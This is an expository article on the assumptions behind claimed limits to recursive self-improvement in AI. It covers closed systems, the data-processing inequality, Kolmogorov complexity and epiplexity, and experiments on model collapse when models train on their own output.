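# Closed-system assumptions behind impossibility results for recursive self-improvement

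## What the limits say and what they assume

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. The modern form of the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdoes every human at intellectual activities can build a better machine than people could, and that machine can build a better one again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

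Recursive self-improvement can involve more than a single program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as feedback in technological development, spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the boundary around the whole research process that produces successor models, a process that may include people. The choice of boundary matters because a new dataset or a second data centre is outside a single program but may be inside a laboratory.

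The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as explicit premises and found that it depends mostly on one of them, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also listed ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may shrink, so that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Or more intelligent systems may not be better at designing intelligent systems.

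Other writers go further and argue that recursive self-improvement cannot happen at all, or cannot continue for long, and some offer proofs. An impossibility result has the form "if these conditions hold, no system can do X". The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but it doesn't show whether any actual machine meets them.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about its assumptions. It proves that no gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a system, can accept all the improvements and nothing else. The proof assumes that the gate is a program that always finishes, that the changed system may run for an unlimited time, and that the verdict must be right for every possible change. If the running time is limited and the list of candidates is finite, checking every candidate finds an improvement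 whenever the list contains one, as measured by a time-limited score. The paper adds that its theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

This is a worst-case result, which means it depends on the hardest instance in a class of problems. A route planner that handles every real road map in a second, but would need centuries for one contrived map, has a terrible worst case but is still useful in practice.

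### Closed systems

Many arguments against self-improvement concern a closed system, which receives nothing from outside after it starts. The arguments differ in which inputs they exclude (data, compute or feedback), and these differences affect which conclusions follow.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, gives the clearest picture of a closed system, which has no inputs or outputs. The system contains a learning agent and its surroundings. An observer outside scores the agent's performance, and Schaul calls the arrangement an improvement process if the scores keep rising. These scores never enter the system, so the agent learns from a stand-in inside it, such as a reward function or a learned critic.

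Schaul derives three conditions for improvement in a closed system. The first is that the feedback that stands in for the observer's judgement must be informative and must match that judgement, even as the agent gets better at exploiting the feedback. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, can use feedback to correct an agent's behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself.

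Besides a good critic, the agent needs coverage, which means that its own experience includes the situations or answers the observer cares about. Even a critic that never ranks a worse answer above a better one does not help if the agent never produces the better one. A task distribution, which gives the probability of each task, usually describes what the observer cares about. If 90% of the calls to a help desk concern lost passwords, a trainee who has practised only on printer faults has poor coverage.

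The remaining condition is capacity. The system needs enough memory and computation to learn what its feedback and data allow. Schaul sets this condition aside as probably a temporary constraint, assuming that computing power keeps growing.

Schaul concludes that, given aligned feedback and broad coverage, only the resources applied limit how far the agent can go. The worked example is a box containing an agent that writes mathematics, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a verifier, here a program that checks proofs, whose acceptance guarantees correctness. The agent earns one point for each newly proved statement in the collection. It may also formulate its own lemmas and store them for reuse. The observer is waiting only for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In the example, the agent learns to break theorems into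 parts, builds up a stock of reusable lemmas, and proves more and more statements, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, since flattery has no effect on a proof checker. For language in general, Schaul judged all the training methods of 2024 inadequate. Asking people for their preferences means the system is no longer closed, while a reward model trained on stored preferences keeps it closed but becomes exploitable. Schaul proposes using a large collection of narrow language games, each with a score that can be defined reliably. This moves part of the difficulty to choosing the games, as Schaul partly acknowledges.

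### Working without people and working without evidence

A system can run without humans in the loop and still receive information from outside. An automated laboratory that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checkers, for example, needs very few people but has plenty of evidence. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, although they are pessimistic about self-improvement through language modelling alone. They worry about a loop in which one family of models supplies the examples, the targets and the grades.

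Self-improvement loops can be divided into three kinds. In a closed distributional loop, a model generates examples and its successor learns to reproduce them, so the successor can at best be a faithful copy. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate almost all of its training data, but a rule set, benchmark, verifier or measurement determines what counts as success. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis (such as an equation or a causal model), derives consequences that were not in its training examples, and checks them against observation or formal rules. Chess self-play is externally evaluated because, even if the program generates every game it learns from, the rules of chess determine who wins, regardless of how the program evaluates the position.

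Schaul's theorem-proving box is closed under Schaul's definition because nothing enters it after the start. It is also externally evaluated under the definition Zenil and colleagues use, because the verdicts do not come from the model. An outside signal is any data, measurement or verdict that the model in training did not generate, so a proof checker sealed into the box at the start keeps supplying outside signals indefinitely. A theorem about systems that get no new data therefore applies to the box, but an objection to models that evaluate their own outputs does not.

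A closed system cannot gain information about the world outside it. The standard measure of such information is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. If rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow, a perfect forecast carries one bit about the weather and a coin toss carries none. The data-processing inequality implies that reworking the forecast cannot add to the information it carries about the weather. This limit matters little to a theorem prover, because its theorems already follow from its axioms, but it would greatly restrict a system studying an unfamiliar disease.

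For Zenil and colleagues, the hard case is a system whose evaluator must also improve. A fixed chess score defines a bounded task, whereas Good's intelligence explosion involves competence spreading into areas where nobody has yet written a scoring rule. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, draws the same distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the surveyed papers study bounded self-refinement.

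### Where the pessimistic case comes from

Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) catalogues the objections to recursive self-improvement. It counts a system as recursively self-improving only if the system gets better at improving itself. His *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) explains that buying more memory does not qualify, but engineering a faster kind of memory would.

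The speed of light, quantum noise and energy set ultimate physical limits on computation. Other limits come from the problems themselves. Checkers is completely solved, so no player can improve on perfect play, and some problems cannot be solved by any program. If the usual conjectures about computational difficulty are right, others will only ever have approximate solutions, which more hardware may improve but more intelligence will not. A third group of limits concerns self-knowledge. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program has a property such as intelligence. Löb's theorem prevents a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system from proving its own soundness, which makes it hard for a program to certify a successor that reasons as it does. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a program that modelled itself completely would use all its memory on the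 model.

These entries differ greatly in strength. The physical bounds are real, though Yampolskiy grants that we are far from the one set by available matter. The checkers example holds only if the task stays the same. The memory objection holds only if self-improvement requires a complete self-model, but programmers routinely improve one part of a program without simulating the rest.

The catalogue also contains an attempted proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. This argument depends on what "can" means. If it covers anything the program might do after any amount of rewriting, the conclusion is true but doesn't rule out self-improvement. If it covers only what the program can do as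 it stands, there is no contradiction. Even under the first meaning, the argument applies only to rewrites that come wholly from the program, which excludes changes prompted by a new measurement. Yampolskiy lists as an open question whether self-improvement could run in an isolated system.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, offers a tighter argument. It starts from a formula of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, *O*, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, *R*:

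d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

If the effort rises linearly with intelligence, *O* = *aI* + *b*, and resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises linearly, *R* = *cI* + *d*, the growth rate approaches the constant *a*/*c*, so intelligence increases steadily without exploding.

Benthall then asks how strongly prediction, a skill needed for almost any goal, resists improvement. He models the predictor as a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior probabilities for hypotheses and updates them as data come in. How well it predicts depends on the accuracy and speed of its updates, its prior, and its data. The agent can make its updates more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent grounds for changing its prior, which is by definition what it believed before seeing data. Better data would help without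 any fixed bound, but the agent has to collect them from its environment.

Benthall infers that an explosion through self-modification alone is implausible, and calls the argument "not a decisive" one. It makes a good case that an agent cut off from new hardware and new data eventually stops improving, though the agent may improve a lot first, since exact updating is computationally infeasible for most realistic problems. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can buy chips and run experiments. Benthall says the resistance of data is unknown, so pessimism about an explosion in that case depends on a conjecture that each further dataset or machine is harder to find than the last.

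### Ceilings, speeds and guarantees

"Limit" has three meanings in this literature. It can mean a maximum level of ability, such as perfect play in checkers. It can mean a maximum rate at which ability can grow. It can also mean a restriction on what anyone can guarantee about a change to the system before adopting it, which does not by itself limit how good the system can become.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats Good's thesis as a question about speed, which depends on the returns a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive gains in further gains. It compares this process to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if that number is below one, compounds gradually if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is well above one.

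A limit on how fast a system improves doesn't always limit how far it can improve. If returns keep halving, as in Chalmers's case, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to a total of about 21%, however many generations follow. Benthall's linear growth has no upper limit. The theorem of Moser and colleagues limits certainty, and a system could improve for decades without contradicting it.

The main families of limit, with the premise each one needs, are these:

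| Family | Conclusion | Premise | What would break the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Processing adds no information about the outside world | No new data arrive | A measurement, an experiment, a fresh dataset |
| Self-imitation | A model trained to match its own output gains nothing and may lose variety | The model's output is the only target | Retained human data; verdicts from a verifier or the world |
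| Fixed machine | Gains in speed and memory use run out | Hardware and memory stay the same | Buying, building or designing hardware |
| Fixed tasks | After perfect performance, no improvement remains | The tasks never change | New or harder tasks, including ones the learner sets |
| Worst-case hardness | Some problems defeat every efficient program | The system must solve the hardest instances exactly | Easier instances in practice; approximate answers that suffice |
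| Experience | Learning an unfamiliar environment takes a minimum number of observations | The learner does not know beforehand how the environment behaves | Prior knowledge, which lowers the minimum |
| Undecidability | No program judges every proposed change correctly | The gate must always finish and always be right, about systems that may run without limit | A time limit and a finite list of candidates; tolerance for missed improvements |

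Opening the system can make the premises about information, self-imitation, the machine and the tasks false. An open laboratory still has to run trials to gain experience, and its gates still cannot correctly accept or reject every possible change.

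## The limit on information when no new data arrive

A fair coin lies under a cup, and a program has to say which side faces up. If nothing the program has received depends on how the coin landed, the program has zero bits of information about it. The program can write a more intelligent successor, and the successor can write another, but each will have only a 50% chance of being right unless it gets data from someone or something that has looked under the cup.

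Partial information behaves the same way. Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time tells the program which side is up. The report carries about 0.53 bits. If the program passes it to a successor and miscopies it 10% of the time, the successor's version is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The program could instead send a million copies with independent errors. A majority vote over the copies would recover the report almost perfectly and bring the successor back to 0.53 bits, but no higher, because all the copies come from a single report.

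The data-processing inequality makes this a general rule. Let *X* be the unknown fact, *Y* the observations a system has, and *Z* anything the system computes from them. The rule assumes that *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, so that for someone who already knows *Y*, learning *X* would not help to predict *Z*. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it *X* → *Y* → *Z*. Whenever it holds,

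*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is the mutual information between the two variables in the brackets.

The proof is short. What *Y* and *Z* together tell us about *X* splits into a sum in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

The vertical bar means "given", so *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. The Markov assumption makes that term zero, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*). Conditional mutual information is never negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*), and the difference is the information about *X* lost in processing.

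### The inequality in a self-training loop

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that learns only from its own output. A model *M* generates a dataset *D*, and training on *D* produces a successor *M′*. With no other input, the chain is *X* → *M* → *D* → *M′*, and using the inequality twice gives

*I*(*X*; *M′*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*)

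The same step applies to every later generation, so no descendant has more information about *X* than the first model had. Developers often start from the old model's weights instead of training from scratch. *M′* then depends on both *M* and *D*, but *D* came from *M*, so *M′* still cannot have more information about *X* than *M*.

The loop uses random numbers at several points, such as when the model samples text and when training shuffles the examples. These numbers don't loosen the bound, because they are independent of *X*. They help produce varied candidates, but selecting the ones that are right about *X* requires something that depends on *X*.

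If an outside signal *S* also reaches the training process, the bound becomes

*I*(*X*; *M′*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *M*)

The added term measures the information the signal carries about *X* beyond what the model already has. A thermometer reading that the model could have predicted exactly adds nothing, even if it is new. The formula gives only an upper bound on the gain, since a model can receive an informative signal and fail to learn from it.

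For the bound to hold, *M* has to include everything the system has stored. If a laboratory trains a model on a tenth of its telescope images and later trains a successor on all of them, the successor's weights may well contain more information about the sky than the first model's, even though no new images have arrived. The inequality still holds because it applies to the laboratory's whole store of data, most of which the laboratory hadn't used to train the first model.

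Li and colleagues go further and call model collapse, the progressive degradation of models trained on their own output, the predicted result of a closed loop. The inequality alone does not support this, because it allows the information to stay constant. The expected losses come from additional causes such as finite samples, which can gradually remove rare outputs. Information about *X* also differs from a test score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method in which a language model writes its own questions and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose until round 4 but had fallen by round 15. The early gain is compatible with the inequality, because training can improve how a model uses the information it already has.

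### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Mutual information is an average, but a parallel theory measures the information in individual strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Two strings share information to the extent that the shortest program that prints both is shorter than the shortest programs for each string combined.

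*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026), which first appeared in 1984, proves that this kind of information cannot grow without new data. Apart from small corrections, neither deterministic nor random processing of one string can increase the information it holds about another. Levin writes, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" The survey *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the size of the corrections. A deterministic computation can add at most the complexity of its program plus a constant. A random computation can gain *d* bits only with a probability on the order of 2⁻ᵈ, so a 20-bit gain is about as likely as correctly calling 20 coin flips in a row.

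Some people have tried to use this theory to prove that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes one such attempt by a Twitter user, @atroyn, who argues that a more intelligent program predicts more of the world and must therefore have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, and that no program can output another program more complex than itself. @atroyn concludes that no program can output one more intelligent than itself.

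The premise about output is nearly true. "Run this program, then run whatever it prints" is a complete description of the successor, so the successor's complexity can exceed the original's by at most a constant. The post rejects the other premise. An ideal Bayesian predictor has a short description, whereas a flawed predictor may need a long one, because the description has to include its mistakes. In one commenter's example, which involves a ball thrown on the Moon, a program that stores a hundred points of the path and draws straight lines between them is longer and less accurate than one that stores the starting position, the velocity and the Moon's gravity.

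Another commenter suggests a more charitable reading, in which the first program is already the shortest that predicts as well as it does, so no better predictor could be shorter. But that is a strange assumption about a program that people wrote, which would almost certainly contain plenty of waste for its successors to remove.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, as several commenters point out. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has almost the same shortest description after one practice game as after 10²⁰, because only the number of games in the description changes. Yet the two versions are enormously different for anyone who wants to play now.

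Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) rejects a version of the argument based on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves this problem for every program up to a certain size must have at least about that much complexity. A closed system without a source of true randomness can't raise its complexity, so it supposedly can't get better at such problems either. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but calls the inference a non-sequitur. The theorem limits how well a program of a given complexity can perform, and real programs perform far below that limit, so raising it wouldn't improve them. Adding random bits to a program, for example, would raise its complexity without giving it any mathematical knowledge.

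Yudkowsky's other examples show how much a short program can produce. A simulated evolution could put 10⁴⁴ organisms through a tournament and print the winner, which would be no more complex in Kolmogorov's sense than the tournament's code. A civilisation spanning a simulated universe might develop from 400 bits. These examples require practically unlimited memory and time, and Yudkowsky grants that a closed system on a laptop may be more limited. They still refute the claim that fixed complexity means fixed ability. But no amount of computation would let a program find out how the hidden coin landed, because nothing connects the program to the coin.

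### Consequences the data already contain

A bound on information limits what a system could extract from its data with unlimited computation. With limited computation, a system may be far below the bound and can improve a great deal before reaching it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros that has a single 1 at an unknown position, with every position equally likely.

Take a list of *n* = 1,024 positions. The complete list identifies the position exactly, which amounts to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A learner that can afford to inspect only *b* positions gets, on average,

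log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits. For *b* = 512 this is 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits. Half the time the learner finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise it learns only that the 1 is somewhere in the other half of the list, which is worth one bit, and the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5. Inspecting 768 positions raises the figure to 8 bits. The list is the same throughout, and so is the 10-bit ceiling that the data-processing inequality sets.

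Zenil and colleagues generalise the example by defining accessible information as the most information about the unknown that any procedure within a given budget can extract from the data. Accessible information never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the information in the complete data. They offer it as a working device for separating the two quantities, not as a new universal measure. Factoring a large number is a more familiar case. The number fixes its factors, but someone who has only the number may need an immense computation to find them.

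A closed system can therefore keep learning in one sense. By searching further, representing its data better or considering a wider class of hypotheses, it may discover something that its data already implied. Zenil and colleagues contrast this with an observation or an experiment, which changes the evidence itself. They also point out that the information bound cannot be used to judge which of two methods is better, since it applies to both a theorem prover and a simple curve-fitter working from the same data.

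### Information for an observer with limited time

Accessible information takes the unknown fact as given and asks how much a learner can find out about it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a learner with limited computing time can get out of a dataset, whatever the structure is for. They imagine an observer who wants to describe data *X* as briefly as possible, using only programs that finish within a time limit *T*. The description consists of a program *P*, which assigns a probability to each possible dataset, and the extra bits that pick out the actual data once *P* is available. The best program minimises the expected total

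|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the datasets that might occur. The length of the best program is the **epiplexity** of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can learn from them. The remaining term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that this observer cannot predict.

Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every sequence is equally likely") describes them as well as any program can. A strictly repeating pattern has little of either.

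The definition is meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes. The most relevant to closed systems is that deterministic computation can't create information, which is true under the older theories up to small corrections. Yet AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm and ended with megabytes of learned strategy in its weights. Finzi and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that the observer has unlimited time. Such an observer could reproduce the trained network from AlphaZero's source code, but a chess player who can't spend thousands of hours of specialised computing time needs the network itself.

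The clearest theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If the seed has *k* bits and the output has *n* bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is only *k*. Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy is close to *n* for an observer restricted to polynomial time (roughly, computations whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length). The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared. The new information is useless to a learner here, because the output looks like noise and its epiplexity stays close to constant.

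To see when computation creates structure, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata. A cellular automaton of the kind they used is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Three rules gave very different results, although all three programs are tiny and take the same computation to run:

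| Rule | What training looked like | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving as computation increased | Medium | High |

Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model that learns these regularities can predict much of the outcome without simulating every step. A process like rule 54 would suit a closed system that generates its own training data. The number of examples doesn't show how useful they are for training, since rule 30 produced just as many.

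Another paradox is that reordering existing data can change what a model learns from them, even though in Shannon's theory two pieces of data carry the same total information whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second format is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from the second format were about as accurate on chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

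A model that learns to match its data can learn more than the process that produced them, because prediction can be harder than production. This addresses the remaining paradox, in which such a model apparently could not. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. In one of the experiments, a short program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the missing entries from the sequence, a skill that the program did not contain.

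None of this violates the data-processing inequality, because epiplexity doesn't measure information about an outside fact. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, a result they describe as very modest. The larger amounts come from measurements on trained neural networks. High epiplexity also doesn't make the structure useful for any particular task. For example, learning how patterns collide in rule 54 gives a model no information about the coin under the cup.

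### A theorem and a physical constant

Suppose a closed system tries to prove theorems from axioms it already has. The axioms determine which statements have proofs, and Shannon's theory assigns zero bits to anything that is not random, so the system's mutual information with a theorem is zero both before and after it finds the proof. The data-processing inequality then reduces to the statement that zero is no greater than zero. Kolmogorov complexity is no obstacle either, because a short program can go through all strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof, and eventually print every theorem. That program would be hopelessly slow. A better prover finds the interesting theorems sooner, and the limit on information doesn't restrict that kind of improvement.

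There are also statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Gödel showed that no program can complete the usual axioms of arithmetic so that they settle every statement without contradiction. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that Levin used the non-growth results to show that programs that make random choices cannot do this with any appreciable probability either. Opening the system would not obviously help. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes correct answers to the halting problem. A system that couldn't check the answers would have no reason to believe them, unless its builders had made it trust the light and the light happened to be right.

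Suppose nobody has measured a certain physical constant. As far as the system can tell, it has 1,024 equally likely values, and nothing in the system's memory depends on which one is correct. Without new data, the system and every successor it designs will be missing the same 10 bits. Yudkowsky's example is that looking at the stars can tell you where in the universe you are, but thinking in a sealed box can't. A perfect yes-or-no measurement supplies at most one bit, so the system needs at least ten measurements to identify the constant. If each result is wrong 10% of the time at random, it supplies at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 19.

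Whether a question is more like the theorem or the constant depends on what the system already has. Old measurements may contain an answer that nobody has worked out yet, and a closed system can then recover it as far as the information in those measurements allows. If a well-established theory relates the constant to quantities the system knows, the system can calculate it.

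## Training a model on its own output

Under the information ceiling, a model that learns from its own output may hold steady or get worse, depending on the training objective, the size of each sample, and what developers do with the older data.

Language models usually learn by minimising log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose a predecessor *Q*ₜ writes the training text and a successor *Q* learns from it. Averaged over everything the predecessor might write, the successor's loss is

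−Σᵢ *Q*ₜ(*i*) log *Q*(*i*) = *H*(*Q*ₜ) + *D*(*Q*ₜ ‖ *Q*)

*H*(*Q*ₜ) is the predecessor's entropy, which does not depend on the successor. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore smallest when the successor equals the predecessor.

Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20%, but the predecessor writes "tea" only 70% of the time. On the predecessor's text, a successor that copies the 70% has an average loss of 0.881 bits. A successor with the correct figure of 80% has a loss of 0.922 bits, which is worse than the 0.912 bits of a successor that has moved the wrong way, to 60%. Zenil and colleagues point out that a change away from the predecessor may be useful, neutral or destructive, and that this objective provides no basis for calling it an improvement.

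### Losing variety through resampling

A real successor sees only a finite sample. In the simplest case it sees *N* independent outputs and copies their frequencies exactly. Let diversity be the probability that two independent outputs from a model differ, which is 1 − Σᵢ *Q*ₜ(*i*)². When the successor produces two outputs, there is a 1/*N* chance that both copy the same training example, and then they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the predecessor, which differ as often as the predecessor's outputs do. On average, then,

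new diversity = (1 − 1/*N*) × old diversity

With a sample size of *N* = 100 per generation, the diversity left after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With *N* = 1,000, it is about 90%. Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 14% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a successor that copies frequencies will never produce it again. Eventually only one output remains. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so quality has no influence on the result.

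Biologists call this process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) equates the resampling step with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Drift is slow in large populations. *Population genetics* (2024) calculates that halving the genetic variation in a population of about a million would take 1.38 million generations.

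By the same arithmetic, 100 generations of exact copying with a million independent samples per generation would preserve 99.99% of the diversity, although some very rare outputs would disappear. Sampling noise alone therefore can't explain a visible decline over a few generations of training on a large dataset. Real networks also don't copy exactly. In the experiments of *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, sequence generators assigned some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than sampling noise alone would predict, but they also retained spurious items.

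### The replacement experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the collection (tokens are words or pieces of words), which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model was trained on this dataset and generated another to replace it.

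Over the generations, perplexity on real test text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The later models still did much better than the original model before fine-tuning, which scored 115. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also strings that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The generated text also repeated many phrases. To rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repeats, and this doubled the perplexity.

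Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. Finite samples miss rare events, a model family may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best model in the family. Their method of generating text probably contributed as well. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the generated text was less varied than a random sample from the model would have been.

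Shumailov and colleagues assume in their mathematical results that each generation sees only the output of the one before. For a bell curve refitted each generation to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, they prove that the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the centre wanders, and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. These results hold in the limit of infinitely many generations, and they acknowledge that complete collapse may not occur in a short experiment.

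### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one arm of the experiment and were added to them in the other. Every generation started from a newly initialised network.

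For every model size, test error rose when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. Adding data also gives later models more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran another test in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories. Error still rose, though more slowly than with replacement. Error rose faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely words.

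GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in this experiment were machine-made. These data stabilised the sequence because they came from outside it and stayed in the training set.

Results for other kinds of data varied more. In models that generate the shapes of molecules, error stayed nearly constant over eight generations as data accumulated. Image models trained on celebrity faces ended up producing a single repeated face when data was replaced. Accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

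Linear regression shows why the old data matter. Suppose each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to labels that the previous generation produced with fresh random noise. The table gives the average squared error at generation *n* as a multiple of the first model's error:

| Training data at generation *n* | Error relative to the first model | At *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
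| Latest synthetic batch only | *n* | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, but *n* times as much | About 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | About 5.2 |
| Original data and every synthetic batch | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*² | About 1.63 |

When batches accumulate, the *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fit 1/*i* as much as the first batch's noise did and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total squared error from this noise never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first batch's contribution.

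Retaining old data limits the damage, but the first model is still the best in the sequence, since nothing in this setup makes a later one better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) likewise stresses that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone, and proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently.

### When accumulation fails

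*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extended the positive result beyond linear regression to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the accumulated data most probable. No real data arrive after the start, so the share of real data in the pool falls towards zero. If the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and a few other standard conditions hold, every later model stays close to the truth with high probability. This requires the number of samples per generation to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

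Barzilai and Shamir also proved that these conditions matter by constructing families of distributions in which the first model is excellent but the second is quite likely to be poor, even though the original data are still in the training set. Neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, so the constructions are stronger evidence against a universal guarantee than they are for similar failures in language models.

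Barzilai and Shamir's result seems to conflict with a proof of "strong model collapse", but they explain that the proof concerns a single round of training in which an inferior predictor supplies some of the labels. According to a survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), the proof shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt the gains from more training data. The predictor's errors are systematic, so a larger dataset with the same share of bad labels doesn't average them out.

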